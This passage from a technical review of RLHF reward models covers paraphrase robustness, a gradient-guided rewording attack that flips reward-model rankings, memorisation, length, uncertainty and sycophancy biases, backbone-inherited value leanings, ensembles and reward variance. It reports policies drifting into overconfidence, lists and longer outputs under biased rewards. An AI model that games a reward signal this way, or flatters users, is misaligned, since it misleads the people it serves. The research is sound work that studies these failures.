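The first term fits the score, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions' scores. With α = 10, the average drop in accuracy across all changes shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 on difficult chat, and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. The drop also shrank for kinds of change that were not in the training data.

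But the drop can also shrink because accuracy on the original pairs falls. On difficult chat, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the changed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, so more than half of the reduction in the drop came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the changed pairs.

The repaired model still selected better responses than a conventionally trained reward model. Wu and colleagues had each model choose the best of 64 responses, and a language model judged the repaired model's choice better in up to 59% of comparisons. When the two choices were almost equally long, the repaired model's choice still won 57% or 58% of the time. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so its judgements may overlap with the repaired model's.

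Other training methods target shortcuts directly. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on reWordBench from rewriting responses to change one aspect of quality at a time.

### Searching for a rewording that fails

*reWordBench* applies predefined changes to every pair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead describes a search for a rewording that makes a particular reward model rank a particular pair wrongly. It defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if the model ranks the pair correctly but some rewording reverses that ranking without changing the substance or which response people would prefer. One such rewording is enough, even if people would rarely write it.

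The search uses the reward model's gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affect the score gap. GPT-4o rewrites the text at those positions, and the process repeats until the ranking flips, up to 15 times.

In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. In the better response, the assistant suggests breathing exercises and mindfulness. In the worse one, it is glad the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it. After the search, the better response began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and the reward model scored it below a reworded version of the worse one. The advice had not changed, though some readers might dislike the breezier tone.

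The search flipped 41% of the pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had ranked correctly in a harmlessness test set. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one flipped 36%. These are success rates for a deliberate attack, so they do not estimate how often ordinary rewording causes a flip. The model had ranked only 62% of the original pairs correctly, and some of those may have been correct by small margins.

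The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for causes inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a few active features from a large set (here 16,384), which makes separate influences easier to tell apart. A classifier given these features could distinguish original pairs from pairs with flipped paraphrases 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier given the hidden states directly. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, the feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 73%, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

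Flips are easier to detect than to explain. Suppressing the 200 features that rose most under paraphrasing restored the correct order in 30% of the flipped pairs, but it also reversed 14% of the original pairs. In a different reward model, suppressing the chosen features corrected 35.4% of the flips caused by paraphrases, while suppressing 200 random features corrected 34.8%. For flips caused by added warnings and endorsements, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. The chosen features therefore help explain why an added phrase changes a ranking, but there is little evidence that they explain the effect of a paraphrase.

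### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what a reward model learns from its training pairs. They trained the same kind of scalar model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. For each preference pair, 20 of the subsets included it and five did not. Counterfactual memorisation is

average P(correct) with the pair in training − average P(correct) without it,

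where P(correct) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the person made. Suppose the averages are 0.95 and 0.40. The difference is 0.55, so the model gets the pair right mainly because it has seen it. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, it could have learned to rank the pair correctly from other people's choices.

The researchers held out all of a user's pairs together. The second average is therefore a mild test of how well scores generalise to new prompts, because the people, prompts and responses are new but the dataset and the models that wrote the responses are the same. One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs with responses from 21 language models. The other, Community, has 137,000 pairs, and a single model wrote all the responses to any one prompt.

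Verhoeven and colleagues used language models to label 84 features of each response, such as its complexity, politeness and compliance with the request. They then trained a small network to predict memorisation from these labels and information about the users and the models. The network explained 39% of the variation on PRISM and 33% on Community.

On both datasets, reward models fitted training pairs especially closely when people strongly preferred one response over the other. Yet the strength of the preference barely predicted accuracy on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only the difficult exceptions.

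The Bradley–Terry loss may encourage the opposite. Widening a correct score gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, so the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. The PRISM result has a simpler explanation, since the training objective used the strength of each user's preference directly. The Community result is better evidence because the objective there did not include preference strength.

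On PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward models' scores was which model wrote each response. The reward models were not given the writers' names, so they must have relied on style. This often works because people tended to prefer the same models. It fails when a usually weaker model gives the better answer, and the reward models often ranked such pairs correctly only after training on them. During policy training, one model writes every response, so identifying the writer cannot help to rank them, but a reward model's preference for a style could still push the policy towards that style.

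On unseen pairs, the reward models also tended to score longer or more complex responses higher, as well as those that did what the user asked. They had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some whose preferred response was a single word.

These associations do not establish causation, and five held-out models per pair give a noisy estimate. The backbone had only one billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger backbone led to the same conclusions.

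### Biases in stronger reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five finished reward models for similar shortcuts. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa. Most of the tests keep the answer fixed and change how it is presented or what the user says about it, so each of these is a rewording test for one suspected bias.

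Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by comparing how models scored an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and two correct ones, of about 170 and 480 words. The older model could not tell the short correct solution from the incorrect one, but it usually scored the long correct solution above the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models overcorrected when they chose training data to remove a preference for length.

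All five models penalised uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model tended to score the confident one higher, although the one expressing doubt would have been more useful.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the older DeBERTa model at the two extremes.

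They also tested for a bias towards particular writing styles. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability it assigned to a response than the other models did, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The test did not control for response quality, so some of the correlation could reflect better answers.

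### Removing a bias from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the final hidden states of long correct answers and of short correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction p. They then replaced each hidden state h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p.

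If the score is a linear function w · h, the corrected score is

w · h − (p · h)(w · p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h.

The correction is therefore equivalent to changing the linear layer's weights so that it ignores direction p. When this works, the backbone has represented length separately enough from quality, and the error came from how the linear layer combined them.

The corrections reduced the biases related to length and uncertainty and, for some models, a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the three corrections combined. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

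The correction can also remove useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward model scored high confidence higher on questions it could answer. Full correction raised the correlation between this preference and the model's ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the version built on Llama 3.1 8B.

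Sycophancy was harder to remove. Any correction that made a reward model less likely to reward agreement with a user's wrong answer also made it less likely to reward agreement with a right one, or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues expect that a single direction is too simple to remove the bias towards particular writing styles.

### How much of this comes from the single score

Reward models that do not score texts separately have many of the same weaknesses. In *reWordBench*, misleading comments reduced the accuracy of Skywork's scalar and generative 8B models to almost the same level. The generative model was much more robust than the scalar model to appended code, but less robust to the quoted response. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a similar weakness in vision-language reward models, which score how well a robot carried out a written goal.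 Rewording the goal changed the reward for the same behaviour, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning solved the problem.

The training data could mislead a reward model whether it outputs a number or a written verdict. If every correct solution in the data has a boxed answer and no incorrect one does, a model that looks only for the box makes no mistakes in training, just like a model that checks the mathematics. Noisy labels make the problem worse, because a simple cue such as length can predict annotators' careless choices as well as their considered ones.

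To isolate the effect of using a single score, researchers would have to train a scalar and a generative reward model from the same backbone on the same preference pairs, then test both on reworded examples. None of the studies above does this. Training on paraphrases and correcting the hidden state each reduced some errors while keeping a scalar output, so at least part of the weakness is not inherent in the scalar format.

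It is also uncertain how often a policy will produce the text that exposes a bias. Under GRPO, a length bias matters only if longer responses to the same prompt score higher. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10. A weak correlation can still matter in a long training run, because it may push the policy in the same direction at every update.

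Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that penalised uncertainty. After 600 steps of GRPO, the policy was no more confident than before. They then repeated the training with a length penalty. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The reward model was biased towards confidence in both runs, but this bias affected the policy only when long answers were penalised.

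A benchmark might not reveal such a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of texts are not always enough to tell a correction that works from one that shifts the policy to another bias, even if researchers know the true quality of every text. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two policies or for best-of-N sampling, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses as well as their correctness.

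## How the model a reward model is built from shapes its scores

The same correction for misplaced confidence helped Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3 8B and harmed the one built on Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model's backbone, the language model it is built from, has already learned from trillions of words before preference training adjusts it with a far smaller dataset. Researchers test how much the backbone still affects the scores by changing it while keeping the preference data fixed.

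### Backbones and benchmark accuracy

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench had a Llama 3 model as their backbone. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether other backbones would give more accurate reward models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They turned 40 chat models, with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models using the same set of human judgements, HelpSteer2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone, so a poor result was unlikely to be due to an unsuitable learning rate.

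The best reward models built on other base models scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than those built on Llama 3 models of similar size, depending on the size group and the training method. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did consistently better than their Llama counterparts.

Pretraining is only part of what distinguishes one backbone from another. Ahrabian and colleagues also built reward models from several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model, with no chat training, gave a reward model that scored 72.9. The open Tülu 3 project had published its version of the model after each stage of post-training, and these gave the following scores:

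| Backbone | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 84.2 |
| After DPO as well | 81.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as well | 80.2 |

Fine-tuning helped mostly on safety and difficult chat. On ordinary chat, the pretrained model already scored 93.9. The later training stages made the backbone worse for reward modelling, especially on reasoning, but the stage-by-stage evidence comes from a single model.

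Developers can't easily avoid trying many backbones. Scores on several ordinary language-model benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more but were poor at identifying the very best backbones. A formula combining two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, an instruction-following benchmark and the number of parameters did better. Adding estimates of how familiar each model was with five kinds of text, such as books and computer code, cut the formula's average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. Some of that improvement may be overfitting, because the formula had ten predictors and was fitted to at most 40 models.

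Ahrabian and colleagues used one small dataset, and a larger one might change the ranking of the backbones. Some of the differences are also unsurprising, since a language model that writes better code should be better at recognising bugs. But two reward models that are equally accurate on pairs with a clear winner could still differ in which of two acceptable answers they score higher, and so train a policy towards different answers.

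### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so researchers can list every possible one-token answer, though not every long response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used this fact in a method now called exhaustive token search. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2.

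The search covered ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on models from the Llama 3 family. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama version ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma version, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama version.

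The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the reward models agreed to some extent, and those with backbones from the same family agreed more. According to the group's 2026 follow-up, backbone alone explained 27% of the variance in how closely the rankings agreed.

That figure includes the effect of anything correlated with the backbone. Christian and colleagues also considered the developer, the number of parameters and how close two models were in RewardBench rank. In the regression that best explained the data, closeness in rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and backbone only 0.05. But models with similar ranks usually had the same backbone. Three of the Gemma models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, and all six Llama models fell between 10 and 20. Because of this overlap, the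 small coefficient doesn't show that the backbone hardly matters.

In the search, common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. This may be a more general effect of pretraining, in which language models learn to give common words higher probabilities. Because positive words are also more common than negative ones, the researchers adjusted for that difference. The frequency effect then remained in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best.

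### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "love" and "freedom" belonged to a wider pattern. Psychologists often sort human concerns into agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships with others). A published dictionary lists words for each, including "freedom", "success" and "ability" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion.

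The researchers had the same ten reward models score the nouns in this dictionary as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing, with small changes of wording, such as "greatest" for "best" or "of all time" for "ever". The other half asked for the worst thing. Using both kinds helps to separate a value from a tendency to score a word highly whatever the prompt. A reward model that treats freedom as especially good should rank "freedom" high among the best things and low among the worst.

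When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

The differences between the two families of reward models had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If two groups have bell-shaped distributions and d is 0.4, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The two families therefore overlap a great deal.

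The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy trained to raise its score. On average, the top ten tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top ten still included more communion words than agency words.

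A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both prompts. These three differences are weaker evidence about values, because they might reflect a tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question.

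### The same difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they were built from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary that are in both models' vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. Both the chat versions and the pretrained-only versions showed these differences.

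They also looked for the largest differences between the two language models without choosing the words in advance. Running the exact solution to the RLHF objective backwards gives the reward that would turn any language model π₁ into another, π₂:

r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the usual arbitrary constant for each prompt. This is DPO's implicit reward, except that the two models can come from different companies.

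Raw log ratios turned out to be a poor guide because they can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose Gemma gives a piece of junk a probability of one in a trillion, and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log ratio is 6.9. If Gemma gives a sensible word a probability of 0.3 and Llama gives it 0.6, the log ratio is only 0.69. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

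½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The sensible word now scores 0.31, and the junk scores almost exactly zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure recovered those words.

For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" had the highest value, making it the token most characteristic of Llama. The token with the lowest value, and so the most characteristic of Gemma, was a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Love" was the second lowest. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, which ranged up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in every pairing.

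The gap between the two words almost always grew with model size. Because the measure gives more weight to probable tokens, the gap also grows when a model puts more of its probability on its single most likely answer, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values.

### How much preference data it takes to remove it

The ten public reward models differed in size and training method as well as in backbone. To hold training constant, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley–Terry loss, the same preference pairs and identical settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 updates and repeated the exhaustive token search on it.

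Training on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork's dataset brought the Gemma and Llama reward models closer together. The Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama version raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages". The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at 9,578 updates.

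The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The final gap depended little on the dataset but shrank as the number of pairs grew. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together.

A larger dataset also meant more updates, because every run went through its data twice. The number of updates alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing long before training ended. More varied comparisons seem to have helped where further updates on the same comparisons did not. But each combination of backbone and dataset had only one run, so chance variation could have shifted the threshold.

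The threshold also does not hold for every base model. A reward model built on a third backbone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Training on the Skywork data did not narrow the gap between it and the Llama version at all, and training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback did not close the gap.

The training method may also matter. The public reward models that put "love" and "freedom" first learned from more than 630,000 pairs but still differed strikingly, perhaps because their developer used hidden-state regularisation, which is designed to preserve more of the backbone. In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This might also preserve more of the backbone than full training would.

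### Why the preference data do not settle the scores

A simple example shows how two reward models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree. Suppose a response's score is h + λa, where h measures how helpful it is, a measures how much it appeals to personal freedom, and λ is a weight that the reward model has to learn. The score gap between two responses is

(h₁ − h₂) + λ(a₁ − a₂).

If the two responses in every training pair appeal to freedom equally, the second term is always zero, so the loss is the same for every value of λ. For a new pair of equally helpful responses in which a is higher by 2 for the first, λ = 0.5 gives a score gap of 1, and the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first response. With λ = −0.5, it predicts 27%. Further training on the original pairs would not show which prediction is right.

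Statisticians call this underdetermination. It does more harm than the missing zero point because a different λ can change which response scores higher. Training adjusts a weight only when doing so reduces the loss, so λ stays close to its initial value from the backbone.

Real preference data usually contain some evidence about λ, but it may be weak. A few pairs will happen to compare an appeal to freedom with an appeal to friendship, and other differences between the responses will obscure the effect. This would explain why the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data but 77,000 pairs did not close it.

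One-word answers probably exaggerate the backbone's influence. Preference datasets mostly compare sentences and paragraphs, so they contain little evidence about whether "love" is a better one-word answer than "freedom". On an ordinary request, such as a question about a tax form, the data should constrain the scores much more. A backbone's leanings would matter most on open-ended questions with several good answers, such as whether to move abroad for work or stay near one's parents. Christian and colleagues did not test long responses to such questions or train a policy to see whether the leanings carried over.

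The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues offers some evidence about answers longer than one word. It had the ten reward models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, whose names averaged two words. The average Kendall's τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they still disagreed considerably. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The last two models were both built on Llama 3 8B, so sharing a backbone does not guarantee agreement. The study also searched for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens and found "LIFE" and "LOVE" among them, but it used only one Gemma-based reward model, so it could not compare backbones.

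### A different random seed is enough

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google found disagreement of this kind in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), before anyone compared the values of Llama and Gemma. They pretrained the T5 language model five times with the same architecture and collection of web text, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the collection the model saw. They then made five reward models from each of the five resulting backbones, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task, and they repeated the procedure at three model sizes.

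The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on pairs of Reddit summaries and 69.2% on pairs of assistant responses, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The differences appeared when the reward models chose among new responses. One reward model picked the best of several responses, and the others scored its choice. As expected, the model that picked the response rated it higher than the others did. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated it lower, and those from other pretraining runs rated it lower still. The gap persisted in larger models. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from a set of 16 more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been harmless, since several of the 16 could have been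 about equally good.

As RLHF trained the summarisation policy, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models built from different pretraining runs agreed least. The policy had begun to produce texts unlike those in the preference data, and on such texts the base model had more influence on the score.

Later work by Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma each shift scores in a direction that is consistent across model sizes and minor releases. This makes their effects easier to measure in advance than those of an arbitrary seed, which can push scores in any direction, but harder to cancel out by training more copies.

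Reward models built on the same base model can still disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attached ten linear layers to one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, froze everything else and trained the layers on the same 50,000 preference pairs. The ten layers gave the same response noticeably different scores. They also disagreed about the gap between the better and worse responses in a pair, so differences in where each layer sets zero can't fully explain the disagreement. But the layers were trained for only half a pass through the data, and some of the disagreement may come from their random starting weights.

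### What ensembles repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores in an ensemble should cancel out some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining seed or only in their fine-tuning seed. They combined the five scores in several ways, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses that the models disagree about.

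The missing zero point gets in the way here. If each reward model has its own zero point for a prompt, the median of their scores is meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it might share some of the ensembles' errors. The ensembles still did better than single reward models when the judge was PaLM 2, a separate language model.

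The benefit extended to RLHF. Evaluation with the larger reward model showed that training against a single reward model often led to overoptimisation. Training against ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds led to it much less often, and only when the members were of the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model.

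Pretraining five backbones takes a lot of compute, and researchers have since tried to get more from ensembles that need less. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores from their ten linear layers. The optimal policy then multiplies the response's original probability by e^(r/(βσ²)), where r is the mean score and σ² is the variance, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β and the mean score are both 1, the multiplier is 2.7 when the variance is 1 and 1.3 when the variance is 4.

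In one experiment, 80 copies of GPT-2 were trained with a variance-adjusted KL penalty and 80 with ordinary PPO. A larger reward model scored 29% of the policies trained with ordinary PPO below the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the adjusted penalty. The average reward was about the same for both methods. On benchmark responses, the variance averaged more than 4, so the adjustment probably also made the KL penalty stronger overall. A uniformly stronger penalty might have achieved some of the same stability.

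An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than rejected ones. After RLHF with an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models mostly produced the same changes, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

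Ensemble members that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of preference pairs. Five Gemma-based reward models would probably all lean towards communion, and their agreement would look like confidence. Combining Gemma with Llama might cancel that leaning, but none of these studies built an ensemble from different model families. Such an ensemble would still inherit any errors from the preference data, and any the families share because they learned from much of the same web text.

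## Why a reward model can help one language model and fail another

Many developers download a reward model to train their own language model, usually choosing one with high ranking accuracy. This works well for best-of-N sampling. In policy training, however, an accurate reward model can greatly improve one language model and barely improve another.

### One policy and seventeen reward models

Malik and colleagues checked how well scores on RewardBench 2 predict both uses. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tülu 3 8B SFT, the Tülu 3 project's version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example responses, write 16 answers to each question in seven test sets, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. Reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

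That figure also depends on the language model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models too, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version. More of these models' 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the different test sets no longer correlated with one another. The researchers therefore kept the weaker model, whose answers varied more in quality.

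The policy training experiments used PPO on the same Tülu model with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 across nine tests before PPO. The version of Tülu trained with DPO, a natural comparison, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu models, with familiar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
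| Three built on Tülu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, accuracy had little effect on the policy's score. The policy trained with the least accurate reward model (49.8) scored 60.2, while the one trained with the most accurate (68.7) scored 59.8. Benchmark scores were useful for avoiding very bad reward models, such as those with reversed labels, but not for choosing among adequate ones.

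The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and picked the best answers in best-of-N sampling, but they were poor training signals. Training with the most accurate of them raised the policy's score by 0.4 points, compared with about 6 for reward models built on Tülu. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. A developer who relied on the original RewardBench to choose a reward model would also have chosen poorly, because the same three ranked highest there.

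The answers in the best-of-N test came from the same model that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently rank the policy's early responses. The problem must have come from something else, perhaps the size of the gaps between scores or the responses that the policy generated later. A late collapse is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. If a policy had improved and then deteriorated, the reported score would have come from its peak.

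The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference pairs had the right backbone, but their training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO. They also picked worse answers in best-of-N sampling than eight of the nine reward models in the top row, so part of their problem may have been that they ranked answers poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

### How much the lineage result covers

The mismatch in this experiment was small. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training. They also share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Malik and colleagues limited the PPO experiment to reward models with the policy's tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. They therefore did not test transfer between model families, such as using a reward model built on Qwen to train a Llama policy.

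A reward model can share the policy's lineage without being trained from exactly the same model. Two of the nine well-matched reward models came from a later Tülu stage, after DPO and reinforcement learning, and they worked about as well as the other seven.

Every run started from the same policy, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might be poor training signals for any policy, whether or not the two share a lineage. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model would settle this. If shared lineage explains the results, the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct should outperform the others in that test.

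Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own backbone, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may therefore reward a Tülu policy for writing more like Llama, whether or not the answers improve. This would add to the effect of any values inherited from pretraining, but nobody has shown that it caused the poor PPO results.

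### Reward variance

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but PPO also uses the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what happens when those gaps are small. For a prompt x and a policy π, they define reward variance as

Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

where y is a response sampled from π and r̄(x) is the average score of π's responses. This equals half the average squared gap between two responses sampled independently. Ranking accuracy on a benchmark belongs to the reward model alone. Reward variance belongs to a reward model and a policy together, because the policy determines which responses count.

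Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0. A policy that writes each of them a quarter of the time has an average score of 0.45 and a reward variance of 0.1625. Another policy, scored by the same reward model, writes only the first two, half the time each. Its average is 0.85 and its reward variance is 0.0025, which is 65 times smaller.

To see why this slows training, imagine a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient of the average score with respect to the logit of response y is

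π(y)(r(y) − r̄).

The four gradients are 0.1125, 0.0875, −0.0875 and −0.1125 for the policy that spreads its probability evenly, and 0.025, −0.025, 0 and 0 for the other policy. The large gap between the good and bad responses does not help this second policy, because it never generates the bad ones.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long policy-gradient training takes to raise the average reward by a chosen amount. The time is at least proportional to

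(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

The result applies to any measure of reward, including what people really want. The proof shows that when the variance is low, both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are small. The higher derivatives matter because the gradient could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

In the example, cutting the variance by a factor of 65 multiplies the variance factor in the bound by the cube root of 65, or about four. Training does not necessarily take four times as long, because the bound gives only a minimum and also contains terms that depend on the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the policy's network. High variance removes one obstacle to training but does not guarantee that training will be fast or useful.

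Low variance is harmful when people see a large difference between responses but the reward model gives them similar scores. If people also find the first two responses almost equally good, the second policy has little left to gain.

### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

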